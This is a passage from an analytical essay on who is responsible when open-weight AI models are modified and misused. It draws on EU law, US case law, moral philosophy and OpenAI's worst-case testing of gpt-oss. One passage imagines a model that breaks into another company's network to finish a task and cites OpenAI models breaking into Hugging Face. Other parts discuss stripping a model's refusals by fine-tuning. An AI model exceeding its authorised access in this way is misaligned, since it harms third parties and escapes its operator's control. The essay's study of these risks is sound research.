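In the deepfake cases, the modifier's purpose is a better guide to responsibility than the amount of computation used. A person who trains a model on 20 photographs of a neighbour and labels the model as sexual has made his purpose fairly clear, however little computation he used. Lawmakers have started to use purpose this way. Britain's Crime and Policing Bill, as Williams and colleagues described it in 2025, would create an offence covering AI models optimised to produce child sexual abuse material.

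Changing an AI system's purpose can change who is responsible for it, even if the model's weights stay the same. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) gives the example of a company that uses a general chatbot, accessed through an API, to build a tool for ranking job applicants. The AI Act classes recruitment as a high-risk use, so this change of purpose makes the company the provider of a high-risk system.

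A purpose test is hard to apply to models that people alter for no particular use. Novelists, security researchers and thieves may all want a model that doesn't refuse, and most of the applications that 10a Labs examined were ambiguous in this way. Hawkins and colleagues also suspected that some makers disguised sexual purposes to comply with the websites' rules. In the extortion case, the attacker's purpose is obvious but the stranger's is not. Under the test, the stranger shares responsibility if he wanted to help criminals but not if he wanted to help security researchers, even though his copy is just as dangerous either way.

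The EU bans "nudifier" systems, which create sexual images of real people without their consent. According to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), the ban covers systems put on the market for that purpose and those put on the market "without reasonable safety measures" to prevent such images. It can therefore apply to a company that did not intend its system to make such images. Providers had until 2 December 2026 to comply. But the ban applies to AI systems, and under the Act a model becomes part of a system only when someone adds other components, such as a user interface. A person who publishes only an adapter might argue that the ban does not apply to him.

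The table applies the three approaches to different derivatives. It shows whose model each one would be, or who would answer for the harm.

| Derivative | Amount of change | Source of the harm | Modifier's purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| The stranger's copy, with its refusals removed | Developer | Developer for the ability, stranger for removing the safeguard | Stranger, if he meant to help criminals |
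| A copy that the stranger taught to hack, when the original could not | Developer | Stranger | Stranger, if he meant to help criminals |
| A hospital's medical model that lost its refusals by accident | Developer | Developer for the ability, hospital for the lost safeguard | Neither; the hospital meant no harm |
| An adapter for sexual images of a real person | Developer | Mostly the adapter's maker, who added the likeness | The adapter's maker |
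| A model retrained with half the original computation that keeps an old flaw | Modifier | Developer | Neither, if the modifier meant no harm |

The amount of change gives a poor answer in the second case, since the developer would answer for an ability it never gave the model. But modifiers can calculate it beforehand, so it is suitable for deciding who must file documents. Purpose is better suited to criminal law, where intent matters anyway. The source of the harm is the most relevant to compensation, though it is the hardest to prove and may leave several people responsible.

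### "Substantial modification" in product liability

The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product, combines parts of all three approaches. Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then makes it available on the market counts as a manufacturer and can be liable for its defects. The directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

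A modification is substantial if product-safety rules class it as such. Where those rules set no threshold, a modification must meet two conditions to be substantial. It must change the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its initial risk assessment. It must also create a new hazard, change the nature of an existing one or increase the risk. Neither condition depends on how much computation the modification uses, so fine-tuning on a hundred examples could qualify.

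The stranger's copy easily meets the second condition, but it is less clear whether it meets the first. If the developer's risk assessment predicted that people would remove the refusals, the stranger could argue that the change was foreseen and therefore not substantial. More careful risk assessments by developers would then make it harder to hold modifiers liable. A court could avoid this result by distinguishing changes a manufacturer planned for from changes it only feared.

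A modifier also has a defence if the defect lies in a part of the product that the modification did not affect, so it again matters where the harm came from. With a car, an engineer can usually tell whether the new part failed. But fine-tuning may change all of a model's weights slightly, so the parties would probably have to compare how the original and fine-tuned models behave.

The extorted company could not claim under the Directive in any case, because the Directive compensates only natural persons. An individual whose private files the attacker had destroyed might be able to claim. But the Directive does not cover free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which could protect a stranger who posted his copy as a hobby.

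The AI Act uses the same term for high-risk systems to mean a change that the original conformity assessment did not foresee and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. CERRE points out that general-purpose systems have no such assessment to compare the change with. The Commission was still preparing guidelines on the subject in June 2026.

Hacker and Holweg want anyone who becomes a new provider under the AI Act to become a new manufacturer under the Directive as well. That would be simpler, but if courts used the one-third threshold for both laws, almost no modifier would be a manufacturer. The Commission has said that its guidelines, which set the threshold, apply only to the AI Act, so courts have a good reason not to use it under the Directive.

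### California's vetoed bill

California came close to making original developers responsible for most derivatives. Its legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the following month. The bill would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. Someone who fine-tuned such a model would have become the developer of a new covered model only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

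Smaller fine-tunes, unmodified copies, and copies combined with other software all counted as derivatives of the original. The original developer had to take reasonable care to prevent its model and these derivatives from causing "critical harms", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The extortion of a single company would almost certainly have been too small to qualify.

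The bill's threshold for a new model was three tenths of the minimum for a covered model, close to the fraction that the European Commission chose a year later. The Commission used its threshold to relieve small modifiers of duties, but California would also have used its threshold to identify the derivatives that the original developer had to consider. The bill made some allowance for loss of control by requiring a developer to be able to shut down only the copies and derivatives it controlled, but it did not limit the developer's duty to take care before release in the same way.

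Opponents objected that developers could not answer for versions they had never seen. Newsom gave a different reason for his veto. He said the bill singled out models by cost and size rather than by how risky their uses were.

### Which modifications a developer can predict

Williams and colleagues also think it unlikely that original developers can predict or address the risks of every modification. This is a serious objection to making developers responsible for all derivatives. A developer cannot know what data someone will add in two years, or which models people will merge with its own, some of which may not exist yet. If a laboratory gave the developer's model a dangerous new ability by fine-tuning it on unpublished research, the developer could fairly say it had no way to test for that ability.

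The objection is weakest for the deliberate removal of safeguards. Anyone can do this easily with a downloadable tool, and people have already done it to thousands of models. A developer can remove the refusals from its own model and test what it will then do, without the modifier's data and without knowing who will remove them, when or why. Casper and colleagues consider tests of this kind necessary for judging the risks of an open-weight release. Accidental loss of safeguards is harder to predict in any one case, as the medical models show, but a developer can fine-tune its model on a few ordinary datasets and measure how much the safeguards weaken.

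A developer that expects people to remove its model's refusals may have no reliable way to stop them except withholding the weights. Williams and colleagues expect that regulators will have to require original developers to reduce the risks from modifications, and think that modifiers may need duties too if they can still raise a risk to an unacceptable level. In the extortion case, the developer could not have known about the stranger. But if it had tested the model with refusals disabled before release and found that it could break into a company's network, it would have known nearly everything that mattered about his copy.

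## The argument that giving up control ends responsibility

The company that lost its files might prove that the attacker's hacking tool got its abilities from the developer's training, and the developer would still have a defence. At the time of the attack it had had no control over the published weights for fourteen months, and it had never controlled the attacker. The defence has four steps:

1. A person is responsible only for what they can control.
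2. After publishing the weights, a developer cannot detect, prevent or stop misuse.
3. What a later user freely chooses to do is that user's own act.
4. Responsibility for the misuse therefore passes to the user.

### Does responsibility require control?

Philosophers call the first premise the Control Principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* defines it as the principle that people are open to moral judgment for something only to the extent that it depends on factors they control. This explains many everyday excuses. For example, if a driver who had no earlier warning has a seizure and hits a cyclist, people don't blame the driver.

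The philosophers Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel pointed out in the 1970s that people often judge one another in ways that break the principle. One of Nagel's examples is a lorry driver who has neglected to have his brakes checked and runs over a child. Most people blame him more than an equally careless driver who met no child, although neither driver controlled whether a child ran into the road. Defenders of the principle can answer that people are wrong to treat the two drivers differently because they are equally blameworthy.

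The Control Principle does not free a developer from all responsibility. Suppose two developers publish equally dangerous models after equally poor testing, and criminals happen to use only one of the models. Under the principle, the two developers are equally to blame, and both can still be blamed for their testing and their decision to publish, because they controlled both.

For the conclusion to follow, the first premise must mean that people are responsible only for what they can control when the harm happens. This is much harder to believe. A man who drops a stone from a motorway bridge no longer controls it when it hits a car, but people still hold him responsible because he chose to drop it. Philosophers call this tracing, because it traces responsibility back to an earlier choice.

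Civil law departs from the premise in another way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* (2005) separates responsibility for causing harm from responsibility for bearing a risk. An employer may have to pay for an employee's careless driving, and a dog's owner for its bite, even if they didn't personally cause the harm, because the law assigns them the risk. A legislature could assign developers the risk of misuse in the same way, whether or not that would be wise. The Control Principle is therefore stronger as a limit on moral blame and punishment than as a limit on who can be made to pay for harm.

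The second premise is mostly true, since a developer cannot recall or monitor downloaded copies. But it leaves out what the developer could have tested, changed or held back before release. It also slightly overstates the loss of power afterwards, because a developer that hears of misuse can still warn people.

### When a free choice breaks the chain

The third premise owes most to *Causation in the Law* (1959), by the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. They argued that lawyers and ordinary people share a way of picking out causes. When someone makes a free, deliberate and informed choice to do harm, people normally trace the harm back to that choice and no further. If a man lends his neighbour a ladder and the neighbour uses it to burgle a house, the neighbour caused the burglary, even though it would not have happened without the ladder.

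Without some limit of this kind, responsibility would have no end. The 2005 encyclopedia entry gives the example of a doctor who carelessly fails to prescribe an effective contraceptive, and the child born as a result grows up to murder someone. The murder would not have happened but for the doctor's mistake, yet nobody thinks the doctor should answer for it. Summers, in *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, reviews experimental psychology and finds some support for Hart and Honoré's account of common sense, in particular their two main principles, that people tend to select abnormal events and voluntary choices as causes. Such experiments can establish how people assign causes, but a court may have reasons to assign them differently.

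Judges in Britain, the United States and other common-law countries apply a similar rule with several conditions. According to a newer Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Causation in the Law*, the later person must contribute significantly to the harm, for reasons the defendant did not supply. He must usually intend the harm, or sometimes be reckless about it; carelessness is not enough. He must also act consciously, without being forced, and be a responsible agent, which excludes young children and people who are insane or very drunk.

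The attacker in the extortion case meets every condition, but the stranger who removed the refusals may not. If he was a security researcher who gave too little thought to who might download his copy, he was at most careless, and his actions would not break the causal chain between the developer and the harm.

Some accidents with AI systems involve no such person. Suppose a technician asks an open-weight model to test his employer's network, and the model breaks into another company's systems to finish the task, much as OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. The technician may have been careless, but he did not choose the break-in, and the law does not treat the model as a responsible agent. The developer therefore cannot rely on the third premise here. Such cases may become more common as people leave models to work alone for longer.

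Hart and Honoré also accepted an exception that matters a great deal for open weights. Another person's later choice does not relieve the first person of responsibility if the danger of that choice is what made the first person's conduct wrong. In *Stansbie v Troman*, an English case from 1948, a decorator working alone in a house went out to buy wallpaper and left the front door unlocked, and a thief walked in and stole a bracelet. The thief chose freely, but the decorator had to pay, because the reason for locking a door is to keep thieves out.

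A developer cannot use a criminal's misuse of a model as an excuse if publishing the model was careless because criminals were likely to misuse it. But this exception applies only once someone has shown that the developer had a duty to guard against criminals. The decorator had taken on a job for the householder and was alone in her house, whereas the developer has no dealings with the extorted company and may never have heard of it. A court would need some other ground for the duty, most likely how foreseeable and serious the misuse was.

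The exception also shows that the conclusion does not follow from the third premise. People would not normally say that the decorator stole the bracelet or caused the thief to steal it. But he gave the thief an opportunity, and the 2005 entry lists providing opportunities among the grounds on which law and morality hold people responsible for what others do. Similarly, the attacker can be the only person who caused the extortion, in Hart and Honoré's sense, while the developer is also responsible for it because the developer provided the opportunity.

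More than one person can be responsible for the same harm. When an employer is liable for an employee's wrong, the victim can often sue the employee as well. Finding an attacker fully responsible for misusing a model therefore does very little to settle whether the developer is responsible too.

### Buytaert's version of the argument

Dries Buytaert (2026), who founded the open-source website software Drupal, defends a more careful view. In July 2026, during the dispute over Kimi K3, he complained in *Responsibility follows control* that people were treating the decision to release a model as the only one that counted. With a closed model, one company usually makes most of the important decisions, while open weights divide them among several parties. The developer controls training, testing and release. A website such as Hugging Face controls which security checks it runs on uploaded files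 and what it tells users about a model's origin. A company that builds a product decides what data and tools the model can reach, and which actions need a person's approval. Users control whether they misuse the result. Buytaert would hold each of them responsible for their own decisions, and he expects that several will often share responsibility for one incident.

He compares this with open-source software. Anyone can copy Drupal and run a fraudulent website with it. The site's owner is responsible for the fraud, and the Drupal project is not responsible merely because the site uses its code. The project is still responsible for what it controls. When somebody privately reports a security flaw, its security team keeps the report confidential while it prepares a fix, then publishes the fix and tells site owners to upgrade.

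The comparison with Drupal is fair for most uses of most models, but weaker for a model that can hack. A fraudster can use Drupal to publish his pages, but he has to think of the fraud himself, and many other programs would work as well. A capable model may find the security flaw and write the attack, which is the part of the crime most people could not do alone.

Buytaert counts the release decision among the things a developer controls, so his principle does not support the four-step argument. In the extortion case, the developer is responsible for deciding to publish the model and for how well it tested the model first, but not for the attacker's decision to extort money. Buytaert gives the example of a bar that serves a visibly drunk customer, which in many American states may be liable if he later hurts someone. The bar controlled whether to pour him another drink, even though it had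 no control over his car.

Buytaert would still let governments block a release only in extreme cases. They would need clear evidence that the release would make catastrophic harm much easier than existing models and tools do, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. By catastrophic he means mass casualties or something comparable, and he expressly excludes fraud and ordinary abuse. The extortion of one company would therefore not justify blocking a release in advance. It could still be a reason to hold a careless developer liable afterwards, but he says much less about that.

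### How American courts treat general suppliers

In three recent cases, the US Supreme Court ruled unanimously for companies that had supplied the public with something wrongdoers also used.

The first arose from an Islamic State (ISIS) attack on the Reina nightclub in Istanbul. Relatives of a man killed there sued Facebook, Google and Twitter under a statute that lets American victims of international terrorism sue anyone who knowingly gives substantial assistance to it. They said the companies knew that ISIS used their platforms to recruit and raise money, and failed to stop it. In May 2023 the court ruled for the companies. It held that aiding and abetting means taking part in another person's wrong in a conscious, voluntary and culpable way (Willamette Law Online's *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023) summarises the ruling). The Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Finds Tech Companies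 Not Liable for Terrorism* explains that the companies had to have helped with the attack itself, not just ISIS in general. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson wrote in a concurrence, quoted by the law firm Akerman, that the decision was "narrow in important respects".

Two years later Mexico lost a case against seven American gun manufacturers, which it accused of aiding dealers who illegally sold guns to traffickers supplying the drug cartels. The Volokh Conspiracy's *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson* (2025) reproduces much of Justice Elena Kagan's opinion. She had little doubt that such sales happen and that the manufacturers know it. But she wrote that a merchant who sells ordinary goods on the open market does not become an accomplice just because he knows some buyers will misuse them. He has to do something more to promote the crime.

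Kagan illustrated the difference with *Direct Sales*, a case from 1943. A mail-order pharmacy sold a small-town doctor at least 300 times as much morphine as an average doctor needed. It offered him special discounts and pressed him to buy more, although the authorities had warned it that lawbreaking doctors were using it as a source. The court upheld the pharmacy's conviction. The gun manufacturers, by contrast, sold to independent distributors, who sold to dealers, and Mexico had not identified the dealers who broke the law.

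The third case concerned music piracy. Record companies sent Cox, an internet provider, more than 163,000 notices in 2013 and 2014 saying that its subscribers were sharing songs illegally. In that time Cox closed 32 accounts for repeated infringement and hundreds of thousands for unpaid bills. A jury awarded the record companies $1 billion, but on 25 March 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that Cox was not liable. Ochoa (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, explains that under the majority's rule a provider is liable for its users' infringement only if it intended them to infringe, and that knowing some of them do is not enough. A plaintiff can prove intent only by showing that the provider actively encouraged infringement or offered a service with no other substantial use.

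Much of this reasoning would help the developer in the extortion case. It offered a general-purpose model to everyone on the same terms and knew only that some people would misuse it. The attacker was at least two steps away, since he got his copy from a stranger. Mexico had also complained that the manufacturers failed to make serial numbers tamper-proof, and the court held that this failure did not make them accomplices. A claim that a developer aided the attacker by failing to make its model's refusals hard to remove would probably fail for the same reason. The result would be different for someone who advertised a model as a tool for extortion, or trained one that was useful for little else.

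But the companies won despite having control. Twitter could have closed the accounts of ISIS supporters, and Cox could have disconnected subscribers, as it readily did when they stopped paying. The court has also ruled against companies that had no control. Grokster and StreamCast distributed file-sharing programs in the early 2000s and had no way to change how people used them afterwards. In 2005 the court held that a company that distributes such a program to promote copyright infringement is liable for its users' infringement, and it found ample evidence that both companies had this purpose. Both had courted former users of Napster, a music-sharing service that the courts had shut down, and both earned more from advertising as use of their programs grew. In this part of the law, the supplier's purpose matters more than its control. The cases therefore support the developer's conclusion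 that it is not an accomplice, but not the first premise of its argument.

They also leave other claims open. All three concern liability for helping someone else's wrong, which requires intent or something close to it. The extorted company could instead sue the developer for its own carelessness in publishing the model. Mexico could not rely on carelessness alone, because a federal statute, the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act, protects gun manufacturers from most lawsuits over criminal misuse. Congress passed it to stop a wave of such lawsuits. The protection has exceptions (Just Security, *SCOTUS Rules for Gun Manufacturers in Mexico Suit But Denies Blanket Immunity*), and it does not cover AI developers.

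The Cox ruling may matter more for closed models than for open ones. The law firm Knobbe Martens expects it to have implications for generative AI services. Ochoa criticises the majority for ignoring a difference between products and services. In 1984 the court held that Sony could lawfully sell video recorders. Sony had no further contact with buyers and could not know which of them would copy films illegally, whereas Cox dealt with its subscribers every month and received notices about particular accounts. On Ochoa's distinction, published weights are like the video recorder and an API is like the internet connection, so an API developer that learns of a particular criminal customer would have a weaker excuse for doing nothing. The majority's rule does not make this distinction, though so far it applies only to copyright.

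### Is publishing weights protected speech?

American developers can also argue that publishing weights is speech, so the First Amendment limits what the government can do about it, whether or not they still control the weights.

The argument started with encryption. In the 1990s the State Department refused, under its export rules, to let Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics, publish an encryption program he had written. A federal appeals court ruled in his favour, reasoning that cryptographers use source code, the form of a program that people write and read, to express scientific ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government settled, so the ruling has no legal force. But two other appeals courts held in 2000 and 2001 that source code can be protected speech.

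Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, denies that this protection extends to weights. An engineer can read source code and follow the idea in it, but nobody can read billions of numbers that way, and people use weights mainly to make a computer do something. He borrows the legal scholar Orin Kerr's example of a padlock. Handing someone a padlock may be the best way to teach them how it works, but that doesn't make the padlock speech, because then every object would be speech about itself. Rozenshtein allows exceptions for cases such as a person posting weights to protest against AI regulation, and for rules that stop people from using models at all. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) also concludes that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights.

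Others base their arguments on what models produce. Bartholdi (2026), in *AI + 1A*, argues that Americans have a right to receive information whatever its source, and that a company's choices about training data, aims and guardrails are editorial decisions like a newspaper's. An article in Lawfare, an American legal publication, treats language models themselves as "pure speech", so the government would have to meet the strictest constitutional test to regulate them. *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, also in Lawfare, argues that a chatbot's answer is not really a message from one human to another, because it may express an opinion that neither the user nor anyone at the company holds. But it accepts that some laws about AI systems and weights could be unconstitutional.

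The Supreme Court has not decided whether model weights are speech, and Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the answer unclear. The paper recommends that any licensing scheme include First Amendment protections either way. That seems sensible for rules that stop people from publishing, because a wrongful ban silences someone before any court has looked at the harm.

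A right to publish would not settle who is responsible afterwards, just as people with a right to speak can still lose a libel case. In the 2001 case, about a program for getting around copy protection on DVDs, the judges agreed that the code was speech but still upheld an order against distributing it, because the order targeted what the program did. Bartholdi's argument may even count against a developer that wants to disclaim its model, because if the training data and guardrails express the company's own editorial choices, it is harder to treat the model's dangerous abilities as somebody else's responsibility.

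### Shedding responsibility by letting go

The main practical objection to the four-step argument is that it gives developers an incentive to give up control. If responsibility depends on control, a developer can escape responsibility by doing so, while a competitor that keeps monitoring its customers remains responsible.

If giving up control ends responsibility, a developer can save money by releasing a model in the more harmful way. In an example with invented numbers, criminals will attempt 100 extortions whether the developer offers the model through an API or publishes its weights, and each success costs the victim $1 million. With the API, the developer spends $5 million on monitoring and stops 90 of the attempts. The other ten cost victims $10 million, which the developer may have to pay because it could have closed those accounts too, so its total cost could reach $15 million. If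 it publishes the weights, all 100 attempts succeed and victims lose $100 million, but the developer owes nothing.

Under a rule based on control, a developer that offers a closed model through an API could be responsible for misuse partly because no monitoring is perfect. For example, if a customer used the developer's fine-tuning service to remove the model's refusals, the developer could be responsible for the altered model because it would still run on the developer's servers.

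Something similar happened with file-sharing software. Napster kept a central index of the songs its users were sharing. In 2001 an appeals court held that Napster was probably liable, in part because it could search the index for illegal files and bar the users who shared them. Later companies, including Grokster, designed programs that needed no central index, which Ochoa describes as an attempt to avoid Napster's fate. Copyright owners then had no index to shut down, and the design protected the companies in the lower courts until the Supreme Court considered their purpose.

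One reply is that avoiding liability is rarely the reason developers publish weights. In the example, publishing saves $15 million but gives up the income from the API, and a company that earns $200 million a year by selling access would not make that trade. This reply is convincing for the most profitable models. It is less convincing for an old model that earns little, or for a company that makes its money from chips or cloud computing and gains when more people run models. The saving also grows with the damage, so the incentive to publish is strongest for the most dangerous models.

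Another reply is that courts could apply the exception for purpose and treat a developer that publishes to escape responsibility as they treated Grokster. But Grokster wanted people to infringe, because infringement brought in advertising money. A developer that publishes to save on monitoring does not want anyone to commit extortion, and may hope that nobody does. It probably also has several respectable reasons to publish, and a court would struggle to establish which reason led it to do so.

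A legislature could instead reduce the burden on developers that keep control. Under American copyright law, websites that host users' files do not have to search for infringement, and they are protected from damages if they remove infringing material when notified and have a reasonable policy for closing repeat infringers' accounts. A similar rule could protect an API developer that monitors sensibly and acts on what it finds. In the example, the developer would still spend $5 million on monitoring but would no longer owe the $10 million.

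Such protection is valuable only to a company that would otherwise face liability. Justice Sonia Sotomayor criticized the Cox ruling on this ground, although she agreed that Cox should win. She wrote that under the majority's rule, internet providers no longer face any realistic prospect of liability for their users' infringement, whatever they know about it and whether or not they act on it. Providers therefore have no reason to earn protection. If the law protected careful API developers but left publishers of weights free of liability, publishing would still be cheaper because publishers would avoid the cost of monitoring.

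In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) worries that heavy restrictions would push people towards models nobody supervises. He cites a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders in which 69 per cent knew or suspected that employees were using AI tools their organisations had banned. If liability made Western developers stop publishing weights, some users would move to foreign models whose makers American and European courts cannot easily reach. This is a reason to be careful about how much liability to impose, but it does not show that the developer had no part in the harm. Gomes himself includes liability for foreseeable harm among the remedies for large-scale misuse.

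The simplest way to remove the incentive is to count the decision to publish as something the developer controls, as Buytaert does. In the example, the developer would then have to weigh the $100 million in likely losses against the benefits of an open release. It might still be right to publish if the benefits were large enough or if criminals could do the same damage with other models. But it could no longer use its loss of control as a defence, because it would have to justify giving up control.

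## The argument that foreseeable misuse keeps responsibility alive

The developer in the extortion case could do nothing to stop the attack on the day it happened, but fourteen months earlier it had complete control over whether to publish the model. It could have foreseen that people would remove the refusals and that criminals would use the modified model to break into networks. It could have tested for that danger, delayed the release or kept the weights to itself. If it took none of these precautions and had no good reason not to, its later loss of control does not excuse it from responsibility for a harm of the kind it should have guarded against.

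The argument depends on what the developer could have foreseen and what it could reasonably have done. A developer that tested carefully and found nothing alarming would have a good defense, even if a criminal later found a use for the model that nobody had imagined.

### Tracing responsibility to an earlier choice

A drunk driver may be unable to control his car by the time he hits a pedestrian. People blame him anyway, because he was sober when he chose to drink and knew he would be driving home. In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza explain such cases by tracing responsibility back to an earlier choice. A person can be responsible for something he does without control if it results from a choice he did control and he could reasonably have known where that choice might lead. A driver whose friend secretly put vodka in his orange juice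 is just as dangerous, but he made no earlier choice that deserves blame.

A California murder case has the same structure. Marjorie Knoller and her husband kept two large, aggressive dogs that killed a neighbour in the hallway of their apartment building. According to Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide to criminal liability for generative AI, there had been about 30 earlier incidents, and Knoller admitted she was not strong enough to control the dogs. She still walked them through the building without muzzles. A jury convicted her of second-degree murder, and the state's Supreme Court later held that the charge required her to know she was endangering someone's life. Being unable to control the dogs did not help her, because she knew this when she took them out.

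A developer that publishes weights also knows that it will have no control over them. Unlike a dog, though, an attacker decides to commit a crime. Tracing responsibility back to the release answers the objection that the developer lacked control at the time of the attack, but not the objection that the attacker's free choice broke the causal chain. That second objection fails only if the developer had a duty to guard against such choices.

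The philosopher Manuel Vargas raised a different problem in *The Trouble with Tracing* (2005). People often could not have foreseen what their earlier choices led to, even when others confidently blame them. In one of his examples, an awkward teenager named Jeff deliberately makes himself more like the obnoxious boys who are popular with girls. Years later, as a manager, he lays off employees cruelly without noticing, because cruelty now comes so naturally to him. He seems blameworthy, but at fifteen he could hardly have foreseen the layoffs. Vargas concludes that either people are responsible for less than they think or responsibility does not depend on tracing as much as philosophers suppose.

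Fischer and Neal Tognazzini replied in *The Triumph of Tracing* (2009) that Jeff did not need to foresee the layoffs. He could have foreseen that becoming a jerk would lead him to treat people badly, as it did. They save tracing by describing the outcome more broadly, but a broad enough description would make almost anything foreseeable.

The problem Vargas raises is smaller for a company than for a teenager, since a developer can pay people to predict misuse and test for it. But a general-purpose model has far more possible uses than an ordinary product, which makes injurious misuse much harder to foresee. Ramakrishnan (2026) points out in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that the maker of a diagnostic or driving model has only one field to consider. A developer of general-purpose models has to consider nearly everything people do with computers.

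### How specific the foresight must be

Every developer knows that somebody will misuse a capable model, just as every car maker knows that some buyers will drive drunk. If this general knowledge were enough to make a developer responsible, the makers of all widely used tools would be responsible for every crime involving those tools. But no developer could foresee that a particular man would attack a particular company on a particular day, so a rule that required such specific foresight would excuse every developer.

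Courts usually ask whether the type of harm was foreseeable. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate*, a Scottish case that reached the House of Lords in 1963, workers had left an open manhole unattended with paraffin lamps around it. An eight-year-old boy was playing there when a lamp fell in and caused an explosion that burned him badly. Nobody could have expected an explosion, but the judges held the workers' employer liable because it could have expected a child to burn himself on a lamp.

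The answer still depends on how broadly a court defines the type. For AI developers, a sensible test is whether they could have used the foresight to decide what to do differently. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to hack into a cryptocurrency wallet and steal from it. The developer could have foreseen this in a general way, but its only precaution would have been to make the model a worse teacher. He thinks it implausible to hold the developer liable merely for making such misuse possible. By contrast, a developer that expects people to use its model to break into company networks can test whether the model can do this with its refusals removed. If it can, the developer can delay the release and warn the makers of vulnerable software.

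A developer also has to decide which attackers it is worried about. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, finds that developers often leave this vague, which makes it unclear what their tests prove. Zhang proposes describing each imagined attacker by technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and available time. For example, a developer could replace "criminals might misuse it for hacking", which is too vague to guide a test, with "one person with moderate skills, a rented server and a month to spare could use it to enter an ordinary company's network". The more specific description fits the extortion case fairly well without naming the attacker or his victim.

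By 2026 the developer of a leading model would struggle to say that such an attack was unforeseeable. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (2026) notes that developers, in their own reports, now treat a major AI-assisted cyber, biological or chemical terror attack as a credible concern. An ordinary extortion is much less ambitious, and so presumably easier to foresee.

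### Bo's account of a programmer's control

In *Are Programmers in or out of Control?*, Bo (2024) applies similar reasoning to criminal law. She considers the programmers of self-driving cars and autonomous weapons, who may have finished their work long before anyone dies. She argues that programmers have causal control over a later harm if they could have understood and foreseen the risk, and if preventing it was part of their job.

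If a badly designed algorithm causes a car to kill someone, the programmer may have been in control of the risk. But he is probably not responsible if someone else mislabelled the training data and he could not have known, or if a pedestrian unexpectedly slips in front of a car that is obeying the traffic rules. Bo's example closest to the misuse of a model is a hacker who puts stickers on road signs to make a car misread them. The programmer's responsibility could then depend on whether he could have foreseen such an attack and should have built in a safeguard.

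Bo says that causal control begins with programming and continues while people use the machine. This is very different from effective control, since the programmer may have no way of stopping the car. The programmer has causal control because his earlier decisions still shape what the car does. It might be clearer to call this tracing and keep the word "control" for a power that someone still has.

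Her requirement that the risk fall within the person's duties is useful because it distinguishes between people in an AI company. An engineer who helped train a model may have foreseen its misuse but had no say in whether to publish it. The risk falls more clearly within the duties of the executive who approved the release and the manager whose job was to test the model. The requirement also means that foresight alone is not enough to make a developer responsible. Somebody must first establish that guarding against criminals is part of a developer's job, which will become easier the more often developers test for misuse and announce that they have done so.

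A programmer's carelessness can support a conviction for negligent homicide under some countries' laws, but Bo says it cannot support one for a war crime. On her account, a developer that should have foreseen a militia's use of its model, but did not, could therefore not be convicted of a war crime for that failure. Lawyers still dispute whether consciously taking a risk is enough for a conviction under the Rome Statute.

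### Helping with a crime without controlling the criminal

Bo leaves aside aiding and abetting, the usual charge against people who help with someone else's crime. This charge does not require the helper to have control over the criminal. In March 1946, a British military court in Hamburg tried three men from Tesch & Stabenow, a company that supplied the SS with Zyklon B, a cyanide pesticide. The company had a legitimate pest-control business, and its managers had no authority over the SS, which used the gas to murder people at Auschwitz.

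The judge advocate, the court's legal adviser, told its members they had to be sure that the gas had killed Allied nationals, that the company had supplied it, and that the accused knew what it was for. The court sentenced the company's owner, Bruno Tesch, and his deputy, Karl Weinbacher, to death. It acquitted Joachim Drosihn, a technician. The judge advocate had advised that even if Drosihn knew what the gas was for, he was not guilty unless he could influence or prevent the supply. The control that mattered in the case was therefore control over the supply, which an AI developer also has until it publishes the weights.

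Courts and lawmakers disagree about what the helper must have had in mind. The tribunals for the former Yugoslavia and Rwanda generally required only that he knew his help would assist the crime and that the help had a substantial effect. The Rome Statute requires him to act "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime. The difference matters most for suppliers who want only money. A merchant who sells poison to a death squad for profit, knowing how the squad will use it, is guilty if knowledge is enough, but he can argue that he is not guilty if the prosecution must prove purpose.

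American criminal law also generally requires purpose. Just Security contrasts two prosecutions to show how courts look for it. The government charged FedEx in 2014 with shipping drugs for illegal online pharmacies despite repeated warnings, but dropped the case four days into the trial. FedEx had given the pharmacies the same service as its other customers. Employees of Backpage, a classified advertising website, rewrote prostitution advertisements to make them look legal and coached advertisers on how to evade its rules. Two of its officers pleaded guilty and a jury convicted three others, under a statute that required a similar kind of intent. Just Security points to how detailed the help was, whether it mainly benefited criminals, and whether the company had built its business around them.

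In the extortion case, the developer would not be guilty under either standard because, unlike Tesch, it did not know that a customer was planning a crime. A supplier can be guilty of aiding and abetting without controlling what happens afterwards, but guilt requires much more than foreseeing that some unknown person may commit a crime.

### OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous

Before OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the larger version as dangerous as an attacker could make it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training software and at least a million dollars to spend on computing. This attacker could not have trained a comparable model from scratch, but could do a lot of further training on a published one.

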